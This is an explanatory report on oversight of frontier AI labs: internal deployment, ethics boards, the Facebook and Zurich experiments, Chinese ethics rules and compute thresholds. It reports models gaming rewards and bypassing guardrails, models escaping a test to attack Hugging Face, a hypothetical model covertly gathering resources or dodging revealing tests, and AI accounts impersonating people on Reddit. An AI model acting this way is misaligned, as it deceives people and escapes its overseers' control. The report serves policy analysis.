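# Oversight of Frontier AI Research Outside Institutional Review: Monitoring and Enforcement

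## What institutional review is and what falls outside it

Frontier AI research is the building, testing and use of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising a contract. Most of this research happens inside private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of it needs nobody's permission. The United States, the European Union and China have begun to regulate parts of the field, mainly when a company offers a model to outsiders. Much of a lab's work happens before then, and some of it never leads to a model that outsiders can use.

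### What frontier research consists of

A model starts as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge collection of text and other data through the network and trains it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for government oversight, points out that this simple task produces surprisingly broad abilities, and that dangerous ones can appear unexpectedly. Nobody writes these abilities in by hand, so people have to test the model to find out what it can do.

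Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros). Several laws use it to define which models they cover. Computation on this scale takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

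Post-training follows pre-training, and its most important method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it passes a test, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, names reinforcement learning as one driver of recent rapid gains, but writes that more capable models also get better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safety guardrails when cheating scores higher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. This makes it harder to say when a model is finished, which matters for any rule that depends on that point.

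Evaluation tests a model's abilities and tendencies, such as whether it can help a novice make a weapon or whether it deceives its testers. The results are not fully reliable. The same report describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and what a model does in real use, and notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model within the company, including for AI research, whether or not it releases the model. The version staff use can be very different from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may have access to the company's private code and permission to launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario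 Amodei, has described its model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

### Why the risk can come before the product

Product safety rules usually assume that harm begins once customers have the product. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR accepts that testing before release makes sense for products like medical devices, but argues that this approach suits powerful AI poorly. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, and a test the week before launch does little to prevent that. An employee could also use the model for a catastrophic purpose long before any customer had access.

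*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) adds two dangers. A company might unknowingly hand its AI research to a model that covertly pursues its own aims, and the model could gather access and resources while helping to build its successors. Or the model might do exactly what its owners want, and speed up their research so much that the company accumulates power without any government noticing. Both dangers are still mostly hypothetical, but an unreleased model can already do damage outside the lab. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

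Outsiders can't easily judge how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. Most of the evidence is anonymous testimony, but one piece is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. The points have no natural unit, so the figure is better evidence that a lead existed than of how much it mattered.

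Keeping a model internal also doesn't mean that it is safeguarded. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use also eventually affects people outside the company. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of release, because the models a company uses for its own research shape which products it can offer later, and how soon.

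### What institutional review is

Institutional review is approval or scrutiny of research by a body with a formal mandate and some independence from the researchers. The body can be an ethics committee, a funder or a regulator.

When a university team wants to try a new treatment on patients, an ethics committee reads the plan before the first patient enrols and can reject it or ask for changes. The funder has already read a proposal and set conditions, and can stop paying. A journal later sends the paper to referees and usually asks for evidence of the ethics approval. If the treatment is a new drug, a regulator is also involved. In the United States, as Kwon and Casper note, drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. These bodies make mistakes, and journal review comes too late to protect the study's participants.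 Still, several groups of outsiders see the work, and most of them can delay or stop it.

A company's training run may not go through any of these reviews. The company pays for it with revenue or investors' money, so no grant committee reads a proposal. The run enrols no patients, and the company can announce the results in a blog post or keep them to itself.

The difference lies in when oversight begins, not in private ownership. Drug companies are private too, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. In both industries, companies must show regulators their work during development. Kwon and Casper find that AI rules mostly require little while a system is in development or internal use, and that most obligations begin when it becomes available to outside users.

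In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Even a strict framework that staff follow carefully isn't institutional review if the company writes it, applies it and judges the result.

The closest thing to outside approval in the United States is new and hard to define. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Officials finalised a testing framework in August without publishing it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes the framework as voluntary, while Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Both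 could be right if companies feel unable to refuse. On either account, government assessment appears to be tied to release, so it would probably not cover a model that stays in the lab.

### Four ways of lying outside review

Research can lie outside review for four different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Research may fall outside institutional review because no reviewing body has jurisdiction over it. This is true of a self-funded training run in a place with no frontier AI law, however large or dangerous the run is, and the lab breaks no rule by telling nobody about it. Only a new law, or a new interpretation of an existing one, would give a reviewing body jurisdiction.

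In other cases a law exists but the developer or model falls below its coverage threshold, which may be set in compute, revenue or spending. Often this is deliberate, because legislators want to spare small firms. The threshold fails when a model below it is as capable as the models above it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested training compute as an initial marker for frontier models but warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance.

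Some work is covered but invisible to outsiders because it stays inside the company. Users complain about a released model, researchers probe it and competitors study it, but a model used only internally produces none of these signals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that this lack of visibility leaves policymakers and the public ill-equipped to measure or govern the risks. This can happen even when a developer hides nothing and meets all its duties, since those duties may require little.

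Finally, a developer may know that a rule requires a report and choose not to make one. A training run hidden from the authorities in this way is undeclared training. A better disclosure form would not reveal it, because the developer isn't filling in the form. The overseer needs evidence from somebody else, such as the chip supplier or an employee willing to talk.

It can be hard to tell invisible work from undeclared work. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word, so two labs could in good faith reach different conclusions about whether their use counts.

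### The four steps of oversight

Any overseer must have authority over the work, learn of it, check the developer's claims about it, and impose a consequence when something is wrong. Kwon and Casper give much the same sequence for ordinary regulation: determine jurisdiction, compel disclosure, assess compliance, and enforce.

A mechanism that fails at any one of these four steps fails as a whole. The laws and bills that Kwon and Casper examined include examples. New York's act makes large developers register, but the register doesn't list the models they run internally, so the state may not learn of work that the law covers. California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the state doesn't get the underlying test data and so has little to check them against. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code,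 training data and weights. However, its sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban wouldn't affect a company that never released its model.

The steps can also block one another. A regulator may need to know how much compute went into a model and what it can do to show that a law covers it, but the regulator can't demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. Kwon and Casper conclude that under the federal bill, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, technically in breach, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the system.

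Learning and checking are the easiest two to confuse, because a report from the developer seems to do both. The report is only as reliable as the developer's candour and tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the distinction as central to California's approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. This reading is more generous than that of Kwon and Casper, who found no independent verification mechanism in the statute. The two readings are compatible if most of the verification system has yet to be built, and Singer and colleagues list a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem among the things California still needs.

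### Why some want more oversight and others resist it

The case for more oversight rests on two familiar arguments. The first is that people outside the company bear much of the harm if a model is stolen or gets out of control, and the company may not count that harm when it makes decisions. The second is that the company holds most of the information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers have incentives to keep important facts proprietary. The public can't prepare for a risk, or vote on it, without knowing it exists.

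Opponents of review object first that it takes up the time of scarce staff and delays work, and a few months is a long wait in this field. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn against stifling innovation. In September 2026 six companies signed White House safety commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes them as keeping the country on a self-regulatory path, and KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that founders and investors in San Francisco warmly welcomed the hands-off approach. These founders and investors have money at stake, but they could still be right about the staff time and delays that review involves.

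Secrecy is an objection to oversight for both commercial and security reasons. Training methods are a lab's most valuable trade secrets, and if a regulator holds a copy, there is one more place to steal them from. Theft is one of the dangers that oversight should reduce.

People on both sides of the debate over approval regimes worry about concentration of power. An approval regime gives power to the officials who run it and favours large firms that can afford the paperwork. Stix and colleagues fear that without one, a company could build up power unseen.

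Review can make things worse if it applies at the wrong point. Mills reports a debate inside the labs about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, because staff doubt that release would be safe. If review applied only to release, those models would go unreviewed just when the people who built them are most worried. Brinton proposes that labs be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. That would narrow the gap between what labs have and what the public can see, but it would also give labs a reason to release models before they should.

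## Why ethics committees and funding rules rarely reach private AI labs

The most familiar kind of institutional review is the ethics committee, usually called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. American universities and hospitals have run IRBs for decades, mostly because federal rules require them. Frontier labs seldom have to deal with one because of the ordinary wording of those rules, not because of a special exemption for AI.

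### How a review board works and what triggers it

A researcher who wants to study people sends an institutional review board a protocol describing the participants, the procedures, the risks and how participants will give consent. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It rules on the protocol before the study begins and can suspend a study that departs from it. Studies with little risk get a quicker review or none.

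The regulation behind this is the Common Rule, so called because many federal agencies adopted the same text. The health department's version is 45 CFR 46 (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). The rule covers a project only if it is research, involves human subjects, and is tied to either the federal government or an institution that has agreed to follow the rule.

Research here means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", a definition Marshall University quotes for its staff. Testing a product only to improve it can fall outside this definition, though the distinction is less clear when a company later publishes what it found. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator gathers information. The investigator must either interact or intervene with the person, or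 use private information that identifies them.

For companies, the federal tie matters most. According to eCFR's *To what does this policy apply?*, the policy covers research "conducted, supported or otherwise subject to regulation by any federal department or agency". West Virginia University's *45 CFR 46* says that even the extra rules for prisoners and children apply only to research supported by the health department, or by another agency that chooses to adopt them.

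Private companies can still come under review through regulation. Food and Drug Administration rules cover experiments that give people a "test article", such as a new drug or medical device, whoever pays for them. A company trialling an AI diagnostic device on patients could well need a review board's approval. A general-purpose model that writes software and answers questions is not normally a test article. Many universities choose to review all their research on people, including privately funded work. A company could commit to the same, but it is not required to.

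### Putting a lab's work through the test

A large training run uses text by and about millions of living people, but public web text usually doesn't make them human subjects under the federal rule on human subjects research. When a researcher gets information without interacting with the person, the rule counts it only if it is both identifiable and private, and a public web page usually isn't private. Customers' conversations with a chatbot are a closer case. The company may also argue that it is building a product, not seeking general knowledge. Even if both arguments failed, the rule wouldn't apply to the run, because no federal agency paid for it or regulates it as research.

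A red-team test, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, falls outside the ethics rules with or without a federal tie, because the testers are learning about the model and not about a living individual. An uplift study does involve human subjects, because volunteers attempt a task such as planning a laboratory procedure, some with the model's help and some without. It avoids board review only because it has no federal tie, and a university partner might bring it under review.

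An experiment on live users comes closest to the research that ethics committees review. Suppose a company gives two versions of a chatbot to different groups of customers and measures which version changes more people's opinions. The customers are human subjects, and if the company wants to learn something general about persuasion, the work is research. The company can start the experiment without review, but a university team with a federal grant would need to take it to its institutional review board first.

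Extending the Common Rule to companies would therefore cover some experiments on people but leave out most of what makes frontier research dangerous. The review would also be narrow. Under the rule, boards weigh the risks of the research itself and "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" (eCFR). A board reviewing an uplift study would ask whether the volunteers were safe, but its remit would not include whether the results might help somebody build a weapon.

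Bystanders are a separate problem. When OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, nobody at Hugging Face was a participant in the research. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the health department's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP), recommends that boards identify and try to minimise risks to living individuals whom the research exposes to harm, even if they don't meet the definition of a subject. SACHRP accepts that worries about boards overreaching are legitimate, but doesn't think they justify ignoring outsiders. Its recommendations are only advisory, and the rule's definition of a subject hasn't changed.

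### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their feeds for a week. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University to test whether emotions spread between people who never meet. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others fewer with negative words. Each emotional post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out of any given viewing of the feed, depending on the user's ID number. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

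The researchers then used software to count emotional words in the users' own posts, which numbered more than 3 million and contained more than 122 million words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect. These differences are tiny, and word counts are an indirect measure of mood, so the study is weak evidence that anybody came to serious harm. But the users did not know they were in an experiment, and some may have been vulnerable.

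The paper came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014, and the public reaction was fierce. According to the *Emotional Contagion* section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, people were outraged because users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and the study had no meaningful third-party ethical review.

A month later, the journal's editor-in-chief explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Cornell's board had decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook ran the experiment "for internal purposes". The journal's own policy was to follow the Common Rule, but Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to do so when it collected the data. Verma expressed concern that participants had not given consent or had a chance to opt out, but let the paper stand.

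Each institution had a reason for not acting. Susan Fiske, the paper's handling editor, told The Atlantic that the authors' letter had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset", according to a report quoted by Retraction Watch, a site that covers problems in published research. That description is hard to reconcile with the paper, which credits both Cornell researchers with helping to design the experiment. The case suggests that, even without bad faith, a study can easily avoid full review by a university's board if the academics help plan it, the company carries it out, and the board sees only the data that come back.

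### Zurich, where there was a committee

A decade later, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a covert AI experiment that did go to an ethics committee. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded awards the other person a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. In one condition, the AI saw only the post. In another, a second model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A third condition used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and another model chose one.

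The team's draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that personalised AI replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those modelled on past winners 9%, against 3% for human commenters. These rates come from 478 posts. The researchers excluded deleted posts, which made up more than half the sample. This could have distorted the rates, though the gap between the AI and the human baseline is large.

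The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. In a post to users, CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, described AI accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had said that one of them checked every comment for harm before it was posted, so these comments had passed that check. The instructions to the profiling model also included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

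The committee acted more sensibly than the outcome suggests. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* cites a university spokesperson as saying that the committee had judged the study "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Those rules banned undisclosed AI comments, so complying would have prevented the experiment in the form it took. But the committee's recommendations had no legal force.

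According to the moderators, the researchers also changed their plan without consulting the committee again, switching from the values-based arguments it had authorised to personalised ones. The researchers had mentioned a provision that let them apply for approval of a group of studies before settling the details of each. The moderators thought this provision invited abuse.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst described the checks she would have applied to the Zurich team's study. She would have asked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge was worth going without consent. Participants would then need a debriefing and a chance to withdraw their data, and the moderators would need to agree beforehand. The study looks weak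 on the second check because, as the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum. The Zurich team replied that artificial settings miss how people really change their minds, which is a fair scientific point but doesn't satisfy the other checks.

Hurst admitted, though, to perhaps not foreseeing that the AI would pretend to be a trauma therapist. A committee reviews the plan before the language model has produced any behaviour.

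The consequences came mostly from outside the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by the approval and gave the principal investigator a warning. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After the story spread, Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Data protection law may have had more force than ethics review. An official told SWI swissinfo.ch that profiling users pointed to possible violations, but the official would first have to work out whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

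### Review that follows the money in biology

Ethics boards protect research participants, but biology also has reviews meant to protect everyone else, and these look more like what AI oversight would need. In the United States, an institution that takes money from the National Institutes of Health for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee review all its recombinant DNA work, including projects funded by others. Federal funders have also required extra scrutiny of experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. A company that takes no federal money can mostly stay outside both systems.

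One important exception is that anyone who holds certain listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government, regardless of who funds the research. These materials are hard to do without and can be traced. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be large numbers of advanced chips.

An executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, was meant to go further. It paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, and gave officials 120 days to replace the existing review policy. For research without federal money, it gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" the work. Where the government lacked the authority to do this, officials were to propose legislation.

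The part of the order tied to grants had effects quickly, and by July 2025 the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of projects. The replacement policy missed its September deadline. The order put no new duty on privately funded labs, and its main penalty, up to five years without federal life-science grants, matters little to a company that never applies for one. A president can attach conditions to federal money by order, but requiring private labs to submit their experiments for approval generally takes a statute. The same limit would apply to an order on AI research.

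### China's committees inside companies

China's ethics review rules apply regardless of who funds the research. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), issued with nine other bodies and in force since December 2023, make companies responsible for ethics review along with universities and hospitals. An organisation doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics review committee. The rules also cover research without human subjects if it may pose ethical risks to health or public order, for example, so a training run could qualify.

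On paper, these committees are stronger than Zurich's. They have at least seven members, including some from other organisations, and approval requires two-thirds of those present. They can suspend or end a project. Outside experts must also conduct a second review of some research, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that make safety-critical decisions. Starting work without approval or going beyond what the committee approved is a violation.

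China then issued ethics review rules specifically for AI. The industry ministry opened a draft for comment on 7 August 2025 and announced the final version on 3 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026) dates the final version to 20 March 2026. The rules are a trial measure and took effect on issue. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) explains that the science ministry coordinates the system, while the industry ministry and other authorities carry it out.

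Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) provides an unofficial translation of the final text, under which the person in charge of a project applies to the company's committee with a plan. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, or 72 hours in an emergency. It then reviews the project again at least once a year, or every six months if the project needs the outside experts. A company without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre that the authorities supervise.

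A company appoints and pays its own ethics committee, and it makes the first assessment of whether a project is risky enough to need review. Under the 2023 measures, it is also the first to investigate its own violations. The AI measures set no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other laws. Geopolitechs compares this system to the way governments regulate medicines, which seems generous.

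China's list of work that requires review by outside experts omits cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. Listed work may also be exempt if another approval or filing system, such as the one for generative AI services, already covers ethics. That system mainly applies to services offered to the public, so a listed project that stayed inside the company would still seem to need the outside review. If so, China's rules would be stricter for some internal models than for released ones, the reverse of the usual American pattern.

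The committees also serve purposes that other countries might not want to copy. According to its translators, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, aims to keep AI from endangering lives or undermining the social order led by the Communist Party. There is also little experience to judge by. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry was starting with a pilot in regions that already host national AI pilot zones. China has shown that a government can write an ethics rule that binds private labs. But it is unclear whether a committee there has ever stopped a major training run, and the rules don't require companies to tell the public.

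### Substitutes that labs and universities have tried

Voluntary reviews cover some of the research that ethics committees and funding rules miss. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors to discuss the effects of their work on society, and its reviewers can send a worrying paper to ethics specialists. This review happens after the research is finished, and the worst outcome is that the paper is rejected. A lab that announces its model in a blog post, without submitting a paper, doesn't go through this review.

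Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who win a grant from a participating programme to complete a review before they receive the money. They must describe in writing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, then discuss this with a faculty panel. Michael Bernstein and colleagues designed the review to address harms to people outside the research, which ordinary review boards leave out. They reported in 2021 that every researcher they surveyed was willing to use it again, and that 58% felt it had influenced their project's design. These are participants' opinions from a single year, so they are better evidence that researchers accept the process than that it prevents harm. Stanford can enforce the review only because it controls the grant.

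Companies have set up boards of their own, with mixed results. Facebook created an internal review process for research after the 2014 scandal. Google announced an outside AI ethics council in 2019 and dissolved it within about ten days, after protests over its membership. Nine members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 when the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones against the board's advice. Members could at least embarrass the company by resigning, which is some protection, but it works only once and only if the company tells the board what it is planning. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power, since it can delay a release, and the companies that signed the White House commitments of September 2026 promised independent board committees.

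### Would a review board for AI experiments help?

In 2013, before the Facebook paper came out, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards" to examine what companies do with their customers' data. A similar board for AI labs could review any experiment that might hurt people inside or outside the study.

A more unusual version would treat the AI as the research subject. The board would ask whether an experiment might harm the model, if models can be harmed, and whether deceiving it would make later systems less likely to trust an honest offer. If models had an unrestricted right to refuse, a model with something to hide could turn down the tests that would expose it. This version might be worth trying as a voluntary policy, but it would do little for the public.

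The best argument for a board that protects people comes from Zurich. The committee there had only a written plan, but it identified two of the main problems that arose later, which were that participants didn't know about the experiment and that the platform's rules forbade it. If the committee's advice had been binding, the experiment could not have gone ahead as it did. This is only one case, but it suggests that an outside reader can spot problems that an enthusiastic research team has convinced itself to overlook.

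Speed is still a serious objection. A thirty-day review is long for a lab that changes its models every week, and a board that had to approve each experiment would soon have a backlog. Approving whole families of experiments at once would be faster, but Zurich's group applications allowed something close to this and left the important details open. A reasonable compromise might be to approve routine work in bulk and require a new application whenever researchers change who is exposed or what the model can access.

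Capture is harder to fix. A board whose members depend on the lab for fees and information will struggle to stop a project worth billions of dollars. Even a university, with far less money at stake, defended the Zurich study after complaints. Outside members help, and a right to publish objections would too, but making a board's refusals binding probably requires a law.

Critics are right that ethics boards under the Common Rule protect subjects and ignore third parties, but a new board could protect both. Stanford's panel and China's measures cover effects beyond the participants. The difficulty is finding reviewers with the right expertise. Judging whether a model could break out of a test environment takes different knowledge from judging whether a volunteer might be upset, and many of the people who can judge the model already work for the labs.

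A review board would probably be most useful for experiments with a clear plan and identifiable people at risk, such as persuasion tests on users, uplift studies, and trials of AI agents on the open internet. It would be much less useful for a large training run, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training and the board might find nothing to object to in the initial plan. To catch these abilities, it would need to see test results as they came in and be able to withdraw its approval, and it would then be doing much of the work of a regulator.

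## How laws decide which developers and models are covered

An ethics board's jurisdiction usually depends on who funds a study and whether it has human participants. Recent AI laws instead set thresholds for how many operations went into training a model and how much money its developer earns or spends. These thresholds let a company work out in advance whether a law applies to it. Legislators want to cover dangerous models, but they use compute and revenue as proxies because those can be measured.

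### Three states with nearly the same definitions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

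Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore concludes that most of the requirements apply only to the most compute-intensive models from the largest companies.

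The calendar-year rule also creates a delay. A company that earned $50 million in 2026 and passes $500 million in March 2027 won't count as a large developer until January 2028.

Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to opponents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can adopt them.

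*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost at least $100 million. That version also covered cheaper models made by distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators added this because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was reportedly very cheap to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. The final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops distillation and follows California's definitions.

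Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Dunne (2026) says the three laws look like a deliberately coordinated set with a shared scope. OpenAI has endorsed that approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Shared definitions simplify compliance, but a model that falls outside California's definition will probably fall outside the other two.

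### A lower threshold in Europe

The EU AI Act has lower compute thresholds and no revenue test. According to CSIS, basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 operations. Heavier duties begin at 10^25 and cover model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Above 10^25, the Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk", though its provider can argue that it does not.

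The European AI Office can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. The Act lists factors to consider, including benchmark results and the number of users, so a small but unusually capable model can still be designated. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

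In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS cites, counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's heavier duties, which start at 10^25, would apply to about six times as many models as California's law, which starts at 10^26.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services use no compute threshold, and they exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

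### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would set national rules and override much of what the states have done. It uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and also counts later training. It divides frontier developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Affiliates' figures count towards both tests, and developers must check their status every month, which avoids most of California's delay.

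Frontier developers of any size would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model they release. Large developers would also need a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and federal registration. Very large developers would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. One of them, Scott Franklin, said it focuses on only a "handful of companies" (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). In early September, the legislative tracker LegiScan's entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported later that month that none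 of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced.

| Law | Models covered | Developers with heavier duties | Start or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
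| SB 315, Illinois | Nearly identical to California | Nearly identical to California | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^23 for basic duties; above 10^25 or by designation for heavier ones | No revenue or spending test | 2 August 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Above 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Introduced 23 July 2026 |

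### Estimating a model's training compute

The standard estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from the steps of training. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

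Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 15 × 10^12 tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 operations, or 9 × 10^25. That is nine times the EU's threshold for heavier duties but 10% below the American one. The estimate counts only active parameters because many large models send each token through only part of the network.

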